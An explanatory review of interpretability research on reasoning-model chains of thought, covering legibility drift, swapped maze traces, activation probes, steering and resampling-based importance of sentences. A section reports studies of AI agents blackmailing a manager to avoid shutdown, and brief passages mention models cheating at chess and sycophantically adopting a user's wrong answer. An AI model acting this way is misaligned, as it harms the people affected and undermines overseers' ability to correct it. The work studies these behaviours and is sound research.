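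However, Tang and colleagues report that simply scaling up the training often produced traces that were hard to read. In the first stage of their final recipe, they penalised the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself. They then took the shortest correct solution to each question, had the model cut redundant passages, and retrained the base model on the results. *Ring-Zero* thus shows that readable traces don't require human examples, though they may require more than a reward on the answer.

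Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest when drift is most likely. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. To measure legibility, they showed other small models part of each trace, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it led to.

For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve most of the problems. In 41% of cases, it gave the right answer first and then kept generating further questions. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with accuracies of only a few percent and had more to learn. Different Llama runs also became harder for one another to follow, which suggests that each changed in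 a different way.

This supports the hypothesis that drift occurs when a model learns new skills and is rare when training brings out skills it already had. But the evidence comes from three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and one dataset, and the models also differ in ways other than how new the task was to them.

### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs meaningful text when the reward does not require it, using a task for which a program can check every written step. The model receives a 30 × 30 maze and must give a path from start to goal. The training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The chain of thought was a log of this search, which recorded each cell when A* added it to the list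 of candidates and again when A* finished with it.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One version learned to write only the path, and another learned to write the correct A* trace and then the path. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each example had a trace from a different maze followed by the correct path for its own maze. They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes in the same three ways, with the traces in English. All the models in the table trained on mazes without loops.

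| Model | Test mazes | Correct paths: no trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small, from scratch | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small, from scratch | Open caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
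| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Open caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

For the small models, training on traces from the wrong maze helped about as much as training on correct ones. None of the traces written by the model trained on these swapped traces was a valid search of the maze it was given. On another type of maze, models trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces.

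Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment that mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy was lowest at intermediate proportions. They did not test another possibility, that an irrelevant trace may help as rows of dots help some models, by giving the network thousands of extra positions at which to work on the actual maze.

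The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward for correct paths. The swapped model's rate of correct paths rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it still wrote no valid traces. In one of the models trained on correct traces, correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is direct evidence that an outcome reward can weaken the link between the steps and the answer.

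### Does this carry over to large models?

The small models had never seen ordinary language, so training did not have to overcome any earlier meaning of their tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, but the table shows that Qwen, unlike the small models, benefited only from meaningful traces. Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces in most tests, while correct ones raised accuracy on long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%. One weakness of this comparison is that Qwen was almost perfect on the training type without any trace, perhaps because it had already been trained on mazes.

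Other studies of pretrained models suggest the opposite. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama and Qwen models were trained to answer questions. Models trained on examples with incorrect steps and correct answers did better than models trained on correct steps. In another study the paper cites, a small model improved substantially on mathematics and coding after learning from traces whose calculations were largely wrong.

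All of these experiments impose the text on the model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy a swapped trace whether or not it helps, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model try alternatives and keep what works. The GRPO runs are closer to how reasoning models learn, but the swapped model started with no valid traces for the reward to reinforce, whereas a pretrained model starts with plenty of meaningful text. The maze experiments show that tokens can be useful without meaning anything to a reader, but they can't show that the tokens of R1 or GPT-5 are meaningless.

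### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers should stop treating the tokens before the answer as thoughts, and that users should not judge an answer by them.

- **The training gives no reason to expect valid steps.** Spreading the final reward equally over the tokens skips the question of which step deserved it. The result, they argue, is close to fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs, whatever the reasoning in them.
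- **Familiar phrases can mislead.** A person who says "aha" has usually just had a change of mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such inner state, and that its next forward pass differs only in having one more token to read.
- **Traces create false trust.** In one of their studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept an answer, including when it was wrong.
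- **What helps a model may not help a reader.** In a series of user studies, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that people rated R1's traces as the least interpretable of four kinds and the most mentally demanding. Yet fine-tuning on R1's traces gave better accuracy than fine-tuning on the traces people found clearest.

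They instead propose thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes a right answer more likely. Such an addition could be gibberish. They recommend deciding whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself.

Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than the phrase "stop anthropomorphizing" in their subtitle may suggest. They accept that traces can contain meaningful passages, but think this may be an accident of training on human writing and may fade with more reinforcement learning. They also exempt work on how the tokens help the model, including the sentence-level studies of Bogdan and colleagues.

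The argument about trust is the strongest, because it applies even to traces that are mostly faithful. The argument about "aha" is weaker, because the model's activations may already encode a conflict between two results before it writes the word, and later passes can use those activations from the cache. Researchers can test whether this happens in a given case. They can also test whether the content of a trace matters to a pretrained model by swapping the text and looking at the activations.

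### What changes in the activations

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family. Some were base models, some were trained to follow instructions, and three were trained to reason. Of those three, two were trained to imitate the traces of stronger models (distillation) and one was trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained probes to predict the correct answer to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from the activations at the last token. High accuracy meant that the answer was available in the activations, even if the model had not written it.

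They first applied the probes before the model had written anything. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, further training raised probe accuracy by at most 2 percentage points over the base model, and the accuracy of written answers by up to 30. In mathematics, the largest gains were 11 and 49 points. Across the tasks, probe accuracy usually rose by less than 5 points. Training therefore did little to improve what a model computes in its first forward pass.

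The difference appeared during the chain of thought. On harder reasoning tasks, probe accuracy rose as the models wrote and ended higher in the strong reasoning models. It stayed roughly level on a test of factual knowledge and fell on an easy deduction task, where it had started near 100%. Some of the rise is unsurprising, since a probe can decode the answer from the activations once the text has stated it.

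To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-following model chains of thought from other sources. When it read text from the distilled R1 model, its probe accuracy followed that model's pattern more closely than its own usual one. Accuracy did not improve with dots or reasoning about an unrelated problem, both matched in length to its own chain of thought, or with repetitions of the question. The base model's activations also improved when it read R1's reasoning. For these models, unlike the small models in the maze experiments, the content of the text mattered and extra positions alone did not help. These results do not show that the models understood every sentence as a person would.

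These results suggest that training mostly improves the text a model writes, since even the base model can use good text. But a probe for the answer cannot detect whether the model reaches it in a new way, and finding that out requires comparing the mechanisms.

### New mechanisms or better timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to rebuild the effect of training by combining a set of reasoning mechanisms, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, with decisions about when to use each one.

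The researchers sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. They trained a vector for each category. Adding this vector to the base model's activations made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would. They then ran the two models together, with the base model generating the text. Wherever the models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, then steered the base model by adding that category's vector to its activations.

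The clearest comparison uses the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 61% of 500 mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained from it with reinforcement learning, solved 96%. Steering based on Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B raised the base model's score to 82%, recovering about 60% of the gap. A version of the base model trained on R1's traces solved 97.5%, but steering based on that version raised the base model's score only to 66%. Across all model sizes and three tests, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained on R1's traces.

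For the reinforcement-learning models, the researchers steered only 5% to 12% of tokens on average. Both the choice of mechanism and the direction of the vector mattered. In two of these models, recovery fell from 77% to between 20% and 28% when the researchers chose the mechanism at random, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for models trained by imitation could also mean that the steering vectors failed to capture mechanisms the base model did have. The method also depends on the trained model, whose next tokens are used to train the vectors and which runs beside the base model throughout to determine when they are applied. The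 result shows how little has to be added to the base model's activations, but not that determining when to add it is simple.

This only appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that differences in the weights matter little even for distilled models, because using good reasoning is easier than producing it. A base model can benefit from R1's text when someone supplies it and still be unable to write such text itself, even with a dozen vectors to guide it.

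Reinforcement learning can also add new skills, not only rearrange old ones. Tang and colleagues describe an early discovery phase, in which their model learned to solve a wider range of problems, followed by a longer phase in which it became more reliable within that range. Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma models also seem to have learned something new. The evidence that reinforcement learning improves the timing of existing skills is strongest where the base model could already do the individual steps, as in much of school and competition mathematics.

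In those cases, the sequence of tokens is worth explaining because it contains much of what training changed. A single forward pass of the reasoning model may look much like one of the base model, while the order of planning, calculating and checking across thousands of tokens is new. Sullivan and Koller also saw the least drift in these cases, so the words are more likely to keep their usual meaning. The text is less reliable where training had to discover a skill. Even a perfectly readable trace shows only that the model stopped to check a result at a certain point. The computation that made it check there takes place in the activations, and Venhoff and colleagues had to take it from the trained model.

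## Finding the steps that matter by resampling

A finished trace shows that a model planned, calculated and checked, but not which of these steps changed its answer. After writing "wait", a model may drop a mistake or repeat its earlier conclusion. One way to find out is to remove a sentence and see what answer the model reaches without it. Bogdan and colleagues did this for their 20 mathematics solutions. They use the term "thought anchors" for sentences that have an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace.

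They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each chosen problem, they used one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-4o then labelled every sentence by its function. About 33% of the sentences were computation, 20% recalled facts and 16% made plans. Another 14% were what the researchers call uncertainty management, such as expressing doubt or backtracking.

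### Forcing an early answer

In the simplest test, Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and made it answer immediately, 100 times. They compared the answers given just before a sentence with those given just after.

By this measure, computation sentences mattered most. But forced answering measures only what the model can already answer at that point. A model that has just chosen the right method but not yet calculated anything can only guess, so this measure attributes the correct answer entirely to the calculation and none of it to the choice of method.

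### Counterfactual importance

Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They kept the trace up to and including $S_i$, let the model continue 100 times, and recorded the final answers $A_{S_i}$.
2. They cut the trace just before $S_i$ and again let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation began with some new sentence $T_i$.
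3. They discarded the continuations in which $T_i$ meant roughly the same as $S_i$.
4. They compared the remaining answers, $A'_{S_i}$, with those from step 1.

The comparison uses KL divergence, the quantity that Sullivan and Koller used to measure language drift. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible answers $a$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

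This is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when $P$ often produces answers that are rare under $Q$. Counterfactual importance puts the answers without the sentence first:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 runs with a sentence and in 30 of 100 runs without it. If we treat all wrong answers as one, the importance is

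$$0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx -0.29+0.88\approx 0.58$$

The measure is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It shows how much a sentence changed the answers but not whether it helped. For example, a sentence that lowered the success rate from 80% to 30% would score 0.53. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the signed change in the success rate.

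Step 3 is necessary because a model often replaces a sentence with a near copy. If 90 of 100 replacements repeat the original in other words, the experiment mostly compares the sentence with itself. To filter these out, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8, the median between the original sentences and their replacements.

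### Why planning outranks computation

Under resampling, planning and uncertainty management steps had the highest importance, and computation and fact retrieval steps had less. Forced answering gave almost the opposite result.

The two tests differ in whether the model can keep reasoning after a sentence is removed. Suppose a model writes "Let me convert this to decimal" and then does five multiplications. If an experimenter removes one multiplication and resamples, the plan is still in the input, so the model will probably do the multiplication a sentence later. If the experimenter removes the plan instead, the model may choose another method. With forced answering, the model has no chance to redo the multiplication or carry out the plan.

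The replacements fit this explanation. When the model rewrote a computation sentence, it seldom changed the meaning, because the earlier text left little choice. It changed the meaning much more often when it rewrote planning sentences and expressions of doubt.

A calculation with a low score may therefore still be necessary. If the model performs the same multiplication in every run, that multiplication will score close to zero even if the answer depends entirely on it. Counterfactual importance finds only the points where the trace could have gone another way, and the answer depends on other steps too.

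Bogdan and colleagues found the same ranking in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it may not hold for all reasoning models. In the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Du and colleagues found that computation steps were among the types that most often shifted the outcome of correct solutions.

Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence on a later one. The researchers calculated how often a sentence with the later one's meaning appeared when the earlier sentence was kept, then subtracted how often it appeared when a different sentence replaced the earlier one. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. After calculating a difference of 89, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would then decide to go through each step again. Adding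 up the 4s in all three digit positions, by contrast, lowered by 0.22 the probability that it would later recheck the hundreds place.

### Following influence through attention

Resampling uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Bogdan and colleagues also examined the network's internal attention from later sentences to earlier ones. Each layer has 40 attention heads, and each head computes its own attention pattern.

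For every head, the researchers averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers called these receiver heads and identified them using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 top heads also tended to pick out the same sentences (an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads chosen at random). These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences, and very little to computation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads on a related 7-billion-parameter model and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the most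 influential.

To test whether receiver heads matter for solving problems, Bogdan and colleagues switched heads off. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64% of the time. Without the 512 heads of highest kurtosis, more than a quarter of the total, accuracy fell to 28%. When the researchers instead removed the same number of other heads from the same layers, accuracy fell to 37%. With 256 heads removed, the two figures were 49% and 53%, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence that receiver heads play a special role is statistically significant but modest.

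The researchers also tried attention suppression, because high attention does not prove influence. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and ran the model over the rest of the existing trace. They again used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed at each later token, then averaged the results over each later sentence. This shows the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. But the model was not trained on text with a blocked sentence, so some of the changes may come from the unusual input.

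The three measures are only weakly correlated. Within a trace, attention suppression and resampling had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Receiver-head attention had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with resampling and 0.19 with suppression.

These correlations were positive in 18 or 19 of the 20 traces for both comparisons with resampling, so the methods appear to have something in common. But a correlation of 0.2 means that a sentence's rank on one measure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in its rank on another. Some disagreement would remain even if every method worked perfectly, because resampling is noisy and the methods measure different kinds of effect. Self-checking sentences, for example, attract a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance. Some of the agreement could also arise because the measures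 share a dependence on a sentence's position in the trace, which affects its receiver-head score, though exploratory checks gave no sign that this had distorted the findings. The correlations support the general claim that some sentences matter more than others, but they don't justify using attention scores, which take little compute, to identify the sentence that decided a particular answer.

### How many bits are in 66666?

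One of the problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the model first settled on 20. The proportion of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, where the model wrote that it should make sure. In sentence 13, the model proposed calculating the number's decimal value and working out how many bits that would need. The proportion rose sharply there, and the sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

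The researchers list five other sentences the model wrote when they resampled this position. Two of them, which proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it "step by step", led to the correct answer, 19. The other three led to a wrong answer, even though one of them began by noting the fact that explains the mistake, that 6 is 0110 in binary.

After sentence 13, the model calculated

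$$6\times16^4+6\times16^3+6\times16^2+6\times16+6=419{,}430$$

This number has 19 bits because it lies between $2^{18}=262{,}144$ and $2^{19}=524{,}288$. The model wrote that this conflicted with 20, redid the conversion, got 419,430 again, and then wrote that leading zeros might not count. The receiver heads attended mostly to sentences that start or finish these stages. Attention suppression linked the decision to check the first answer (sentence 12) with both the statement of the conflicting result (sentence 43) and the suggestion about leading zeros (sentence 66).

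Forced answering misses the turning point at sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion and still could not give the right answer. A reader might pick sentence 66 instead because it explains the error, but the model had already calculated 19 twice by then.

The example shows how the methods can work together, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, and their account of the stages is an interpretation of the attention patterns.

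### Removing an idea that comes back

Cutting one sentence does not always remove its content. If "I should check the units digit" is cut, the model may write the same thing three sentences later. The final answer then stays the same, and the idea appears unimportant because the experiment never removed it.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the target sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the target. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample again from that sentence. They repeat this until no close match appears or they reach a maximum number of rounds.

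They then use the runs from which the idea has disappeared to calculate a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\,T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The condition now covers the replacement at position $i$ and every sentence after it. If the model keeps returning to a decisive plan in a trace, the ordinary measure may be small while the stricter one is large.

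The stricter measure can also exaggerate a sentence's importance. A run that never again contains a sentence like "I will email him a threat" is unlikely to end with a threat, whether or not the original sentence caused anything. The idea may be absent because the run went another way. Selecting runs without the idea would therefore tend to raise the measured values, so high values for plans need some caution and low values are more convincing.

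### Self-preservation in a blackmail test

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025 to test whether AI agents would harm their own organisation. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a consulting firm's email. It learns that a manager called Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair.

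The models' reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A natural explanation is that the models resort to blackmail because they want to survive. If these sentences drive the decision, removing them should make blackmail less common.

The researchers tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

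Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, and usually disappeared after one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which is roughly what a change from 50% to 52% or 54% would give if there were just two outcomes. A 50% rate measured over 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

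Plans, such as emailing Kyle to make clear that his affair would come out, scored higher. This pattern appeared only with the stricter measure, since the ordinary one had given all types of sentence fairly similar scores. Macar and colleagues suggest that the decision comes from recognising the leverage and forming a plan, and that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations.

This is good evidence that writing "My primary goal is survival" does little to cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence about whether the models act to preserve themselves. Removing the sentence leaves in place the emails about the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model can respond to these in every continuation without mentioning survival, and a self-preservation motive could exist in the activations alone. Macar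 and colleagues describe their result as suggestive because their measures don't examine the activations.

### Edits the model could have written

A researcher can also insert a sentence and see what changes. Many earlier experiments inserted handwritten text, but the model may correct that text, as with the change from "96" to "86" in the addition example.

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those with the meaning they want, such as doubt about the current plan. For comparison, they insert three kinds of off-policy sentences with similar meanings: handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' traces, and sentences the same model wrote in other contexts.

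In the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the outcome. On-policy ones had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour altogether. The researchers also classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion:

| Scenario | Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, plan kept | Plan changed |
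|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Blackmail | Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Another model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Same model, other context | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
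| Whistleblowing | Resampled (on-policy) | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them. Handwritten sentences immediately changed the model's plan in 64.7% of cases but had little effect on whether it eventually resorted to blackmail. Many of these changes must therefore have faded or cancelled out later in the trace, so a researcher who looked only at the next sentence or two would overestimate the edit's effect.

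Some of the difference may come from how well the sentences suited their context. In one trace, the model was considering Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model carried on and quoted an email about Kyle's keycard. In another, the model was speculating that Kyle's lover might have the passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," responded to that idea, and the model turned to a different plan. Making the text more probable did not close the gap, since sentences that an AI agent composed with access to the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones.

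In their talk on the paper, Macar and colleagues suggest that models overwrite off-policy text because they treat it as "not me" or "not relevant". *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the "not me" explanation. Recent reasoning models were only slightly able to detect edits to their chains of thought, and were about as good with other models' traces as with their own. But a model can ignore an irrelevant remark or correct a mistake without recognising tampering.

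The advantage of on-policy edits was less clear in mathematics. Models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and they changed their plans after 55.1% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones. However, resampled sentences had the highest average score on a separate five-point scale of local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

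On-policy editing also works only for sentences the model sometimes writes anyway, such as an expression of doubt. Testing the effect of a sentence the model would almost never write requires an off-policy edit.

### Cost, similarity and outcomes that never vary

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A 4,200-token trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 continuations, at 100 per sentence. If these average half the length of the trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens to explain one answer. Macar and colleagues consider the approach better suited to analysis after the fact than to monitoring a model as it works.

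Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present AttriCoT, a method that needs less compute than resampling. It deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the rest of the existing trace becomes. This takes about one forward pass per sentence and no new generation. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher, depending on the model, than the better of two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' attention-suppression method. Some advantage is to be expected, because the test measures how far a sentence's probability falls when the sentences each method ranks highest are deleted, which is close to what AttriCoT estimates. AttriCoT can show which earlier sentences made a given sentence likely but, unlike resampling, it can't show what the model would have done if it had taken another route.

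The results of resampling depend on what counts as the same meaning. Because Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity, about half of all replacements count as different by definition. For some sentences, fewer than ten different replacements remain, and the estimate becomes unreliable. Numbers are a particular problem because an embedding model would probably rate "6 × 65536 = 393216" and the same line with one wrong digit as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the runs in which the model made such an error, and these are the runs that could show that the calculation mattered. This may be part of why computation scores low.

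Resampling also becomes less informative as a model's answers become more consistent. If a model gives the same answer in all 100 runs with a sentence and all 100 without it, the KL divergence is zero, even if the model could not have solved the problem without a chain of thought. This is why Bogdan and colleagues chose problems of medium difficulty and left out the part of each trace after more than 98% of continuations agreed on an answer.

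Steps can also be redundant. If either of two checks would catch an error, removing just one has no effect, so both appear unimportant. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which resamples the steps of AI agents, points out that methods that change one step at a time can't divide the credit between such steps. It instead uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of the other steps and require even more runs. It also notes that resampling one step redraws every random choice after it, so a change in the outcome may come from chance in the later steps.

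One advantage of resampling is that it doesn't require access to a model's weights. Gerson and Aditya used it through an API to study which actions led GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro to cheat at tic-tac-toe and chess.

### Anchors outside mathematics

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the analysis on legal reasoning in a five-day project at the end of a training course. They had Claude write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence and used the 18 for which a model returned a guilty verdict in three to seven of ten attempts. In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's apartment. The law presumed that anyone with more than 28 grams intended to sell it, but the defendant said he used several grams a day and had bought in bulk.

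They sampled 100 continuations per sentence from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces, and again found sentences with a large effect on the verdict. But these mostly recalled facts of the case, and planning sentences were less prominent. JeaniceK and colleagues think this is because a verdict depends on weighing many facts, while a mathematics problem depends on choosing a method. Fact-retrieval sentences were also among the most common in these traces, so many of them would be anchors even if they were no more influential on average than other sentences.

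The different measures overlapped little in the legal cases, but the comparison is weak because the team used different models for different methods. In a small Qwen model, attention and resampling importance had a correlation of 0.23, and most anchors received less attention than the average sentence. Some apparent links between distant sentences may have come from repeated wording. For example, masking showed a strong link between two sentences 16 places apart, but both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold".

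*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used resampling to study why models agree with a user's wrong answer. In one conversation, a user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks a geology question and suggests a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model at first favours the right answer. In its fifth sentence it brings up the village and leans towards the user's suggestion, which it favours from then on.

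Duszenko counted a sentence as an anchor if it changed the rate of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, based on 20 continuations. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the traces in which the model gave in to the user contained an anchor, compared with 13% of those in which it stayed correct. Duszenko concludes that giving in depends on single sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many. But the starting point could explain much of this difference. The model usually resisted the user, so most traces probably began with a high chance of a correct answer. That chance has to fall somewhere in a trace that ends in agreement with the user. In a correct trace, it can stay high throughout, and it starts too high to rise by 50 points.

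## Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

Resampling a single trace takes thousands of continuations, so people and programs that audit reasoning usually read the trace instead. Reading works only if the text shows which steps affected the answer, and a text can be easy to follow without showing that. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts a chain of thought as legible if a person can follow it, even if they learn nothing from it about the final output.

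Du and colleagues tested how well the text of a reasoning trace shows which steps matter. In their opening example, a model working on a competition geometry problem wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. About 85 steps later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer. The second led the model to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Nothing in the wording of the two remarks suggests such a difference.

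### The advantage of a step

The measure behind these figures comes from reinforcement learning. The value of a partial trace $s$ is the probability that the model, continuing from there, earns a reward $r$ of 1:

$$V(s)=\Pr(r=1\mid s)$$

The reward can stand for a correct answer or for the answer the original trace gave, right or wrong. Du and colleagues mostly use the second, because they want to explain what the model actually did. The advantage of a step $a$ is the change in value when the model adds it to the trace:

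$$A(s,a)=V(s\circ a)-V(s)$$

The remark about point A has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Each step here has its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives all tokens in an attempt the same one.

Advantage understates the importance of a step that the model nearly always writes. Suppose a model writes a certain step in 90% of its continuations, and succeeds 90% of the time with it and 40% of the time without it. Its expected success rate before the step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so the step's advantage is only 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. Du and colleagues prove that dividing a step's advantage by the probability of writing something else gives the difference in success rate between writing the step and writing something else, which here is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. They did not measure this difference because, like counterfactual importance, it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as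 the same.

### Finding jumps in noisy estimates

Du and colleagues estimated each value from 50 continuations. With so few, a comparison of two neighbouring steps can easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points, and a trace with hundreds of steps will also show many differences by chance. They therefore assumed that the value stays level for a stretch and then jumps, and looked for the changepoints:

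1. An algorithm divides the trace into stretches of constant value. It adds a boundary only if the fit improves by more than a set penalty, chosen so that at most 2% of simulated traces without any jump receive one.
2. The researchers pool the continuations on each side of a boundary. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 of them.
3. They call a step consequential if the value changed there by more than 10 points with at least 95% probability, and if the data place the jump at exactly that step.

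Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 passed. When the researchers split the continuations in half, 97% to 99% of the steps they selected using one half were confirmed by the other, compared with 10% to 36% for step-by-step comparisons. The method is weaker where the value changes gradually. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, the method credited a single step 81% of the time.

### Models as readers

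The traces came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which can run with or without a long "thinking" phase. With thinking off, the models still write out steps, but fewer. Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten responses per problem, or 1,800 per model. With thinking on, they tested only the smallest model, on three of the benchmarks, and dropped responses longer than 600 steps.

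The researchers then asked other language models to read the responses and identify the steps that mattered. A judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and rated that step's advantage from −1 to 1. A critic was a similar model fine-tuned on measured values from the same generator's traces. Both had to rank the steps by importance.

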